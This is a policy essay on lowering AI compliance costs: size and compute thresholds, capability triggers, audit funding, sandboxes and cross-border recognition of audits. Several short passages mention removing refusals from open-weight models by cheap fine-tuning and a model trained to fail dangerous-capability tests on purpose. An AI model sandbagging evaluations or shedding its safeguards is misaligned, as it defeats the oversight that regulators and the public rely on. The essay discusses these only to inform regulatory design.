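France's experience suggests that firms may avoid growing past a size threshold that triggers many obligations at once. When a French company reached 50 employees, it had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow a more elaborate procedure for large redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen examined French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of companies fell sharply at exactly 50 employees.

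Garicano and colleagues used the size of that drop to estimate what the rules cost. If a company stays at 49 employees when it could profitably employ 55, its owner must expect the rules to cost more than the lost profit. The researchers estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, because some productive companies stayed too small and French wages did not fall enough to offset the cost. With fully flexible wages, the estimated loss would have been 1.3%. These estimates depend heavily on the economic model and do not count everything workers gained from the rules.

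Some of the drop may also reflect false reporting. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much smaller drop at 50 employees in payroll records than in companies' tax returns. A company that has 53 employees but reports 49 avoids the rules without giving up growth, so the economic loss is smaller, but enforcement is weaker than it looks.

American companies had to have their financial controls audited if outside investors held shares worth at least $75 million. The rule was meant to protect investors, but it gave some managers a reason to keep their companies small and make them look worse. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) compared companies below the threshold with similar groups that had less reason to stay small. The companies below the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported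 lower earnings, which can keep a share price down.

How far AI companies would do the same depends on how much profit they would lose by staying below the threshold. At a 10% profit margin, a $1 million audit costs a developer the profit on $10 million of sales. Only a developer that expected revenue between $500 million and $510 million would gain by limiting its sales to avoid the audit, and few would bother.

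Avoiding a compute threshold is much easier. A developer could stop training at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and lose very little performance, since models improve slowly with added compute. It could also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Regulators should watch for a cluster of models just below the 10²⁶ threshold, and should be able to apply the same obligations to a model below it that matches the abilities of those above.

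### A small firm with a dangerous model

The strongest argument against exempting small firms is that a model's danger does not depend on the size of the firm that made it. A start-up could train a specialised model that designs harmful viruses, or download somebody else's powerful model and remove its safeguards.

Compute thresholds can miss dangerous specialised models, which may need little compute. The nonprofit Arc Institute trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. To limit misuse, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Another laboratory could include those genomes and stay far below the compute thresholds. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of frontier AI would miss such a model, because it could be dangerous in one field and score poorly on general tests. The AI Act also excludes models developed and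 used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Modifying a model is easier still. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor to remove most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat, a model with open weights. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, or parameters, can run and retrain it without the developer's permission.

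The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. A ten-person company could download one, train away its refusals and sell the result.

That company would probably fall outside the frontier rules. Illinois would not require an audit because the company's revenue would be far below $500 million. In the EU, non-binding Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest treating a business as the developer of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A hundred hours on one modern chip comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a millionth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

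Auditing every company that modifies a model would be a poor answer, however. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million by late 2025, most of them harmless variations. Criminals would ignore the requirement anyway. Checks are more useful before the original developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. For its open-weight gpt-oss model, OpenAI tested how far further training could increase dangerous abilities and invited outside experts to criticise its methods. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, though, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

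### Triggers based on ability

A capability trigger addresses the problem more directly by applying the same duties to any firm whose model passes a stated test, such as giving a novice working help with a biological weapon. Whether a model needed safeguards would not depend on the company's size or the amount of compute it used.

Training compute is useful for deciding which models to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use it as a first filter that leads to closer examination, not as the final measure of risk. Other filters could select models that were trained on dangerous biological data, or that were built by further training a base model a regulator has already listed as dangerous.

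Suppose 1,000 releases a year pass through these filters, and ten are dangerous. A quick automated test detects 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag about 59 models, of which 49 or 50 would be safe. If experts then spent 150 hours checking each flagged model, the work would take about 8,900 hours a year and require between seven and eight full-time experts. Giving all 1,000 releases the 900-hour review described earlier would require 750.

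The quick test would still miss one dangerous model every two years on average, and a developer could train its model to fail on purpose. A stricter test would miss fewer but flag more harmless products. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would spare many of the wrongly flagged firms an expensive audit. Those regulators would have to resist pressure from companies facing launch deadlines.

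Capability triggers have two further weaknesses. Developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, which makes the cost of compliance harder to plan for. If the duties begin only when a company knows its model is dangerous, a sensible lawyer will advise it not to test, so the law must require testing for every model that passes the first filter.

A small company that passes the trigger should still be reviewed, but it could get help paying. An AAL-1 review costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, which a company with $1.5 million in revenue cannot pay. Brundage and colleagues worry that start-ups in this position would give up on launching. If ten small firms a year needed such a review, a fund financed by a levy on the largest developers could cover them all for $3 million to $6 million. The fund could ask for repayment from later profits, which would give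 companies some reason to consider whether a release was worth making.

### Other ways to lower the cost

#### More time

Phase-in periods suit duties that mainly involve building procedures. Under EU rules, a growing company normally keeps its SME status until it has exceeded the limits for two accounting years in a row, which gives it time to hire. American securities law lets many newly listed companies wait up to five years before they need an outside audit of their financial controls. Illinois gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies as large, which seems short by comparison, given how few firms could do the audit.

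Delaying audits is a bad way to ease the burden on developers when the risks are gravest, because the danger begins when a model is released or used inside the company. With a two-year phase-in, a developer that releases six models a year could release a dozen before its first audit. It would be safer to give new developers extra time to put management procedures in place, but not to delay tests of dangerous abilities.

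#### Free tools

Public bodies can build a test once and let everyone use it. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and Singapore's AI Verify toolkit includes tests of fairness and robustness. For hiring tools, a public agency could maintain a bank of paired CVs. If the bank saved each of 500 makers 150 hours of work at €60 an hour, they would save €4.5 million in total. The agency would need to keep some of the pairs secret so that makers could not tune their products to the test.

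Software cannot choose the right criterion or correct the faults it finds, so a small firm will still need some expertise. The firm also needs the tools early. The omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring products after sale, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply. A firm that started in good time would have written its own monitoring plan by then.

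#### Relying on the upstream audit

A good audit of Orrery could cover the security of the model's files, its training data and its known faults. Sieve's auditor would then test only what depends on Sieve, such as how it ranks CVs, the instructions it gives the model, and whether recruiters can overrule it.

If this saved 100 hours per product, and 1,000 companies had each built one high-risk product on Orrery, it would save 100,000 hours, or the yearly audit work of 83 people. The companies would also stop sending Orrery's developer 1,000 slightly different questionnaires.

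SOC 2 reports show one way to divide the work, since they can list the controls that the customer must operate for the supplier's own controls to be effective. An audit report on Orrery could similarly state that its conclusion holds only if the business building on Orrery keeps certain filters switched on and does not retrain the model.

The law has begun to support this arrangement. The amended AI Act now lets regulators fine a supplier that fails to make the required written agreement on what it will share with the maker of a high-risk product. Free, open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if their weights are open. In Colorado, developers will have to describe a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations to deployers, and notify them of material updates. Sieve's maker can then give the same document to every shop that uses the tool.

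Updates are the main difficulty, because Sieve's maker may not notice that Orrery's developer has replaced the audited version until Sieve's rankings change. The upstream report should identify the exact version audited, and Orrery's developer should give notice before withdrawing that version.

Reliance also concentrates risk, because one mistake in Orrery's audit would affect 1,000 products. And it favours large suppliers. If customers accept only products built on an audited model, a small developer with a good but unaudited model will lose business. Public funding for audits of a few widely used open models would reduce that disadvantage.

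#### Sandboxes

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. Companies tested new financial products on a limited number of real customers, with safeguards and advice from the regulator. In the first year, the authority accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of those went on to test their products, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

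Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering a regulatory sandbox, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The regulator chose promising companies, which might have attracted money anyway, so they also compared early entrants with companies that were chosen but entered later. The results were similar. They attribute the gain partly to lower uncertainty about regulation and partly to investors learning more about the companies. These results don't show whether the products were safer or compliance was cheaper.

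The AI Act protects a company in a sandbox from administrative fines under the Act for what it does there, provided it follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any harm it causes. It leaves with a report that market regulators and notified bodies must take into account in its favour. Sieve's maker could use the sandbox to settle an expensive question early, such as how recruiters should supervise the rankings.

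Most small firms are unlikely to get into a national sandbox before they need to comply. The omnibus moved the deadline for these sandboxes to 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. A company that started a six-month test on that date would finish after the rules had begun to apply. If all 27 member states took 25 companies each a year, they would admit 675 a year, while thousands of firms may make high-risk systems.

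Sieve's maker could not use the EU-level sandbox, which is for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and products built into very large online platforms. The sandbox's promised priority for small firms will therefore do little for the many start-ups that build on somebody else's model.

National authorities could help the firms they turn away from their regulatory sandboxes by publishing what they learn from the firms they admit. The Act allows them to release a company's exit report if the company agrees. They could make that agreement a condition of free entry and remove trade secrets before publishing. Other hiring-software start-ups could then use the answers one of them got over six months in the sandbox.

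## How can firms selling across borders avoid repeated audits?

Suppose Sieve's maker is in Dublin and wants to sell its hiring tool in the EU, Britain, New York City, Colorado and California. In the EU it must do its own assessment of Sieve and write the technical documents. Britain has no comparable AI law, but employers there must obey equality and data protection law and will want evidence that Sieve lets them comply. New York employers need an independent bias audit every year. Colorado will require a description of Sieve's uses, training data and limitations. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep records of automated hiring decisions for four years and treat bias testing as relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

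| Item | Can one piece of work serve every market? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Sieve, its uses and its limits | Almost entirely | Format and detail |
| Accuracy and security tests | Mostly | The EU requires the fullest records |
| Bias test | Partly | The groups, the formula and the applicants |
| Human oversight | Partly | The EU regulates the product's design; Colorado gives rejected applicants a route to human review |
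| Notices to applicants | Hardly | Wording and timing |
| Independent auditor | No | Only New York City requires one |
| Registration and CE mark | No | EU only |

Some of these differences matter, but others, such as having to describe the same training data in five formats, protect nobody. New York's audit uses American categories of race and ethnicity and leaves out age and disability, which a British employer also has to consider. In much of continental Europe, employers don't record ethnicity at all. A tool that ranks New Yorkers fairly might also misread German CVs.

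If *n* is the number of markets, *C* the hours of work common to all of them and *L* the hours of local work in each, then

*separate files* = *n* × (*C* + *L*)

*shared file* = *C* + *n* × *L*

If an audit takes 120 common hours and 80 local hours in each of five markets, sharing the common work reduces the total from 1,000 hours to 520. At €60 an hour, Sieve's maker would save €28,800, or about 0.5% of its revenue. The 400 local hours would remain unless governments changed their rules.

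### The patchwork dispute

American trade associations call differing state rules a patchwork. TechNet, which represents technology companies, made this complaint about a draft of SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it cited similar but distinct proposals in Ohio and Connecticut, and warned that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". It also expected two parallel audit regimes within California, because legislators were negotiating separate audits for companion chatbots.

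The Business Software Alliance made a similar case in a statement of 14 August, warning that a separate Californian regime would add "fragmentation" (BSA, 2026). In a letter eleven days later, it added that the ISO/IEC committee on AI had already published more than 20 standards, and that the bill required the state to align with such work only "to the extent practicable" (BSA, 2026). OpenAI, a member of the Alliance, supported the bill.

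TechNet objected mainly to an official Californian standard for products that "substantially exceed" the legal minimum, which legislators later removed, on 24 August. The final law designates audit firms instead. If Ohio and Connecticut did the same, an audit firm might have to apply for designation in all three states. The firm would initially bear the cost, but would probably pass part of it on to clients through higher fees.

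Supporters of state laws can reply that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois largely match. Davis Wright Tremaine lists differences including the agencies in charge, whistleblower protections and the Illinois audit. California and Illinois also stop their cities from adding AI rules, while New York's law does not address this.

The reply is accurate, but it concerns laws that apply to only a few very large companies. Sieve's maker has to follow hiring laws, which differ much more from one another. The trade associations describe a real problem for small firms, even though the law they were opposing does not require any company to have an audit.

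### Where federal pre-emption stands

Congress could replace these state rules with a federal law that overrides them (pre-emption), but it had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts by other means. An executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

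The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Commission has this power. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's first AI law. The case might have clarified the question, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June discussion draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors, or state rules for companies that deploy or use AI.

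New York City's bias audit requirement would therefore probably remain in force, because it applies to employers. Orrery's developer would gain much more from the bill than Sieve's maker would.

On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. This would protect the public better but do less for companies that sell in many states, since two strict states can still require different things. Someone would also have to decide which of two different audits protects people more.

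*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington event on 1 December where the two sides argued over these choices. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. He cited laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. Such a conflict is worse than duplication because shared paperwork cannot resolve it.

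Democrats take control of the House in January, but any bill must also survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). A company planning its 2027 sales should therefore expect the state rules to stay in place.

### Five ways to reuse an audit

#### Mapping tables

The simplest tool is a table that matches parts of one standard to parts of another. In 2023 the US standards agency NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one that links NIST's risk management framework to Singapore's AI Verify. Sieve's maker can use such a table to find where an existing record fits and what is missing.

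However, requirements under similar headings can differ. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI in general, while the AI Act's quality system has to ensure that a particular product complies with the law. A mapping table also doesn't oblige any regulator to accept anything.

#### A common evidence file

A company can keep one file of test data, results, design decisions and incidents, and produce each local report from it. The file should contain detailed results as well as summaries. If Sieve's maker saves every applicant's score, a New York auditor can calculate impact ratios and a British customer can compare age groups from the same test run. Saving only the New York ratios would mean testing again for the British customer.

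The file must also identify the version of Sieve that produced each result, since the product changes every two weeks. If privacy law limits the transfer of applicants' data between countries, the auditor can run the calculation where the data are stored and export only the totals.

#### Acceptance of equivalent reports

A regulator can agree to accept a report written for another purpose. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state agency must reduce duplication where practicable by accepting reports and audits that meet "substantially similar requirements". This applies only "for purposes of this section", which governs how an audit firm becomes an IVO. An audit firm might reuse an assessment of its own competence, but the clause gives Sieve's maker no right to use a European report in place of a Californian one.

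The clause would have applied more widely under the July draft, where the same section also covered standards for auditing AI products. Legislators kept the clause in August, but removing those standards left it with little use.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois go further by letting developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state requirements. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it includes audits, so developers cannot use it to avoid being audited.

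#### Recognition of accreditation

Accreditation lets buyers and regulators trust an auditor they don't know. National accreditation bodies inspect one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's decisions as equivalent. If a British body accredits a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 under such an arrangement, a customer in Japan has good reason to accept the certifier's certificates.

The arrangement binds the accreditation bodies, not governments or customers. It concerns the auditor's competence, so it can't make two different sets of criteria match. It would help Sieve's maker most with large corporate customers, who could accept one certificate instead of each sending an auditor.

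#### Treaties

In a mutual recognition agreement, governments promise to accept each other's assessments. Most such agreements let a body in one country check products against the other country's rules. A manufacturer in Tokyo can then use a Japanese assessor for the European market, but its product still has to meet European requirements. A deeper agreement would treat the two countries' rules as equivalent, so one assessment against either set would be enough. Governments rarely agree to this, because each would give up control over what its citizens can buy.

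Even modest agreements can fail. The EU and the US included medical devices in their 1998 agreement, but that part never became fully operational. In May 2021 the EU let the medical device chapter of its agreement with Switzerland lapse during a wider political dispute. Swiss manufacturers, which had sold freely in the EU, then needed representatives there.

### Selling into the EU from outside

Under the AI Act, a foreign assessment body can do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The EU's older recognition agreements predate these rules, so governments would have to extend them or negotiate new ones.

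Until then, a foreign specialist can work as a subcontractor. A notified body in Munich could hire a laboratory in Singapore to test a face-recognition system if the system's maker agreed, but the notified body would remain fully responsible for the result. None of this would save Sieve's maker money, since it doesn't need a notified body.

A maker outside the EU also has to pay for an authorised representative there, which it must appoint in writing before it sells a high-risk system in the EU. The representative checks that the maker has completed the conformity assessment and written the required documents, keeps copies for ten years, and answers the authorities. If it believes the maker is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the regulator. Non-EU developers of general-purpose models need a representative too, unless they release open-source models without systemic risk.

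The representative doesn't repeat the assessment, and one appointment covers all 27 member states. The fee is still a fixed cost. At a hypothetical €5,000 a year, it would be 0.08% of revenue for a company the size of Sieve's maker but 2% for a start-up in Nairobi with sales of €250,000.

### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program offers the best working model. It lets a manufacturer have its quality system audited once for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US, instead of separately for each country. A pilot began in 2014 and the full programme in 2017.

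The manufacturer hires an audit firm that the five regulators have jointly approved. The auditors follow a common script based on ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, with extra questions for each country. A manufacturer can leave out the questions for countries where it doesn't sell. The full audit happens every three years, with smaller audits in the years between.

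Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5, so a "serious" problem means the same thing to every regulator. They must report the most serious findings to the regulators within five working days. Regulators also inspect the audit firms' offices and watch their staff at work.

| Country | How the regulator uses the report | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | As evidence on the quality system, often in place of its own audit | Decides whether to list the device |
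| Brazil | In place of its own factory inspection for higher-risk devices | Issues the manufacturing certificate and registers the device |
| Canada | As a condition for licensing all but the lowest-risk devices | Reviews and licenses the device |
| Japan | To replace or shorten an on-site inspection | Reviews the quality system on paper and approves the device |
| United States | In place of routine inspections | Approves devices and investigates suspected problems |

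Several thousand manufacturing sites have joined the programme. Much of this growth came after Canada made participation compulsory in 2019, so it doesn't prove that manufacturers found the audit cheaper.

The savings depend on where a company sells. Audit firms set their own prices, but suppose a day of auditing costs $2,500, separate audits take four days per country, and the joint audit takes six days in total. A company selling in four of the countries would pay $15,000 instead of $40,000. A company selling only in Canada might need five days for the joint audit, and would pay $12,500 instead of $10,000. Small manufacturers complained when Canada changed its rules, and the regulators later shortened the audits for some of them.

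The EU takes part only as an observer. Its notified bodies may consider the programme's reports in their follow-up audits but cannot simply accept the certificate.

AI regulators could copy the medical programme's common script, shared scale of faults and joint inspection of auditors, but they would first need similar rules. The five medical regulators could combine their audits because they already required much the same quality system. New York's bias formula and the AI Act's product rules have little in common. The medical programme also lets each national regulator decide whether to approve a product. Similarly, an AI programme could check once how Sieve's maker handles complaints and updates, and leave the bias test to each market.

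### What Singapore's pairs learned

Singapore tried cross-border testing before it had rules to enforce. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, from February to May 2025, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, many of them foreign. Each pair chose which risks to examine and which tests to run on a real product, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical records.

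The pilot's main report drew four lessons. The first was to test the risks that matter in the particular use, which general model benchmarks often miss. The second was that hardly anyone had suitable test data ready, so the pairs had to create realistic and hostile examples themselves, often with help from a language model.

The pairs also learned to check the steps inside a product as well as its final answer. If a chatbot gives wrong advice, for example, the tester needs to know whether it found the wrong document or misread the right one. Finally, language models could grade large numbers of answers cheaply, but only after people had written careful instructions and compared a sample of the grades with their own.

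These lessons suggest that mutual recognition has a limit. If the right test depends on the hospital, its patients and its language, a hospital abroad can reuse the method and some of the examples but can't rely on the score. A test report should therefore describe its method, data and results separately, so that a foreign auditor can repeat only the part that has changed.

The pilot was small, its participants were willing, and it issued no certificates that another country could have recognised. In practice, it mainly introduced buyers to testers and gave both some experience. Singapore followed it with a permanent testing sandbox in July 2025.

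### Firms outside the rich countries

Most mutual recognition schemes rely on each country having auditors to recognise. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have used at least 234 known algorithms. The paper found no fully published audit of a system in use in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

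The accreditation bodies and certifiers behind ISO/IEC 42001 are also almost all in richer countries, although India has begun to adapt its system. A start-up in Nairobi may have to hire a London auditor at London prices to win a customer in Frankfurt. The auditor may also lack suitable tests. Studies in India found that commercial face and speech recognition worked much worse for Indian users than Western benchmarks suggested.

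The few existing audits show what others might find. One examined a Latin American government's system that scores 3.9 million children for risk. The system's developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, but at the threshold the system used, it missed about one in four of the children it was meant to flag. The auditors finished in March 2020, but the authorities never published the audit, and the researchers describe it without naming the country.

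Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditors are scarce because funding is lacking, and that they will appear once somebody pays for them. Both work with Eticas, which carries out audits, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their evidence gives it some support. Development banks and aid agencies paid for all their audits, and small teams completed 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific on modest budgets.

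But money would not solve everything. Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it was denied access. The researchers call weak state institutions the "binding constraint", since a government may have nobody able to act on a finding.

Their main proposal is that aid agencies and foundations require every AI grant to include an independent evaluation with published results. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in international development is $350 million to $600 million a year. If audits cost an illustrative $50,000 each, 1% of that funding would pay for 70 to 120 audits a year, several times the number published in the whole past decade.

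Such grants should pay local auditors where possible, or pair them with experienced foreign ones as Singapore did. Otherwise the money would pay for audits without developing local auditors that other countries could later recognise. Exporters would also benefit if rich countries helped local accreditation bodies join the international arrangements for AI, so that a certificate from Nairobi would be accepted in Frankfurt.

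### When recognition would lower standards

Mutual recognition lowers standards when one side's check is weaker and companies can choose it. If New York accepted the EU's conformity assessment for Sieve, the maker's self-certification would replace an independent audit. If the EU accepted New York's audit in return, it would get a table of ratios with no pass mark instead of checks on data, security and human oversight.

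Repeated audits also catch faults that a single audit would miss. If auditors in two countries each find 80% of serious faults and their mistakes are unrelated, one audit misses 20% of the faults, but the two together miss only 4%. If the countries recognise each other's audits, a company pays for one audit instead of two, but the share of faults missed rises from 4% to 20%. If a third country joins whose auditors find only 40%, a company that prefers a lenient audit can go there, and 60% of the faults are missed.

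A second audit of Sieve may not be worth its price, because the maker can correct a biased ranking and compensate the people it harmed. A second audit of Orrery's ability to help build a biological weapon costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. Governments could accept one another's findings on how Orrery's developer manages its records while still testing the most dangerous abilities separately.

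When countries accept the same certificate, a bad one can affect all of them. The French company PIP sold breast implants across the EU with the approval of a German notified body, but filled many of them with industrial silicone, which it hid from the auditors. Because the certificate was valid in every EU country, authorities in the other countries had little reason to check the implants again. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

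An agreement on AI audits should therefore let each regulator inspect a product when it suspects a problem, as the US still does under the medical device programme. It should also let a country quickly suspend recognition of an auditor without ending the agreement. The participating regulators could share the cost of repeating a random sample of audits and publish the results by country, which would show where companies were going to get lenient audits.
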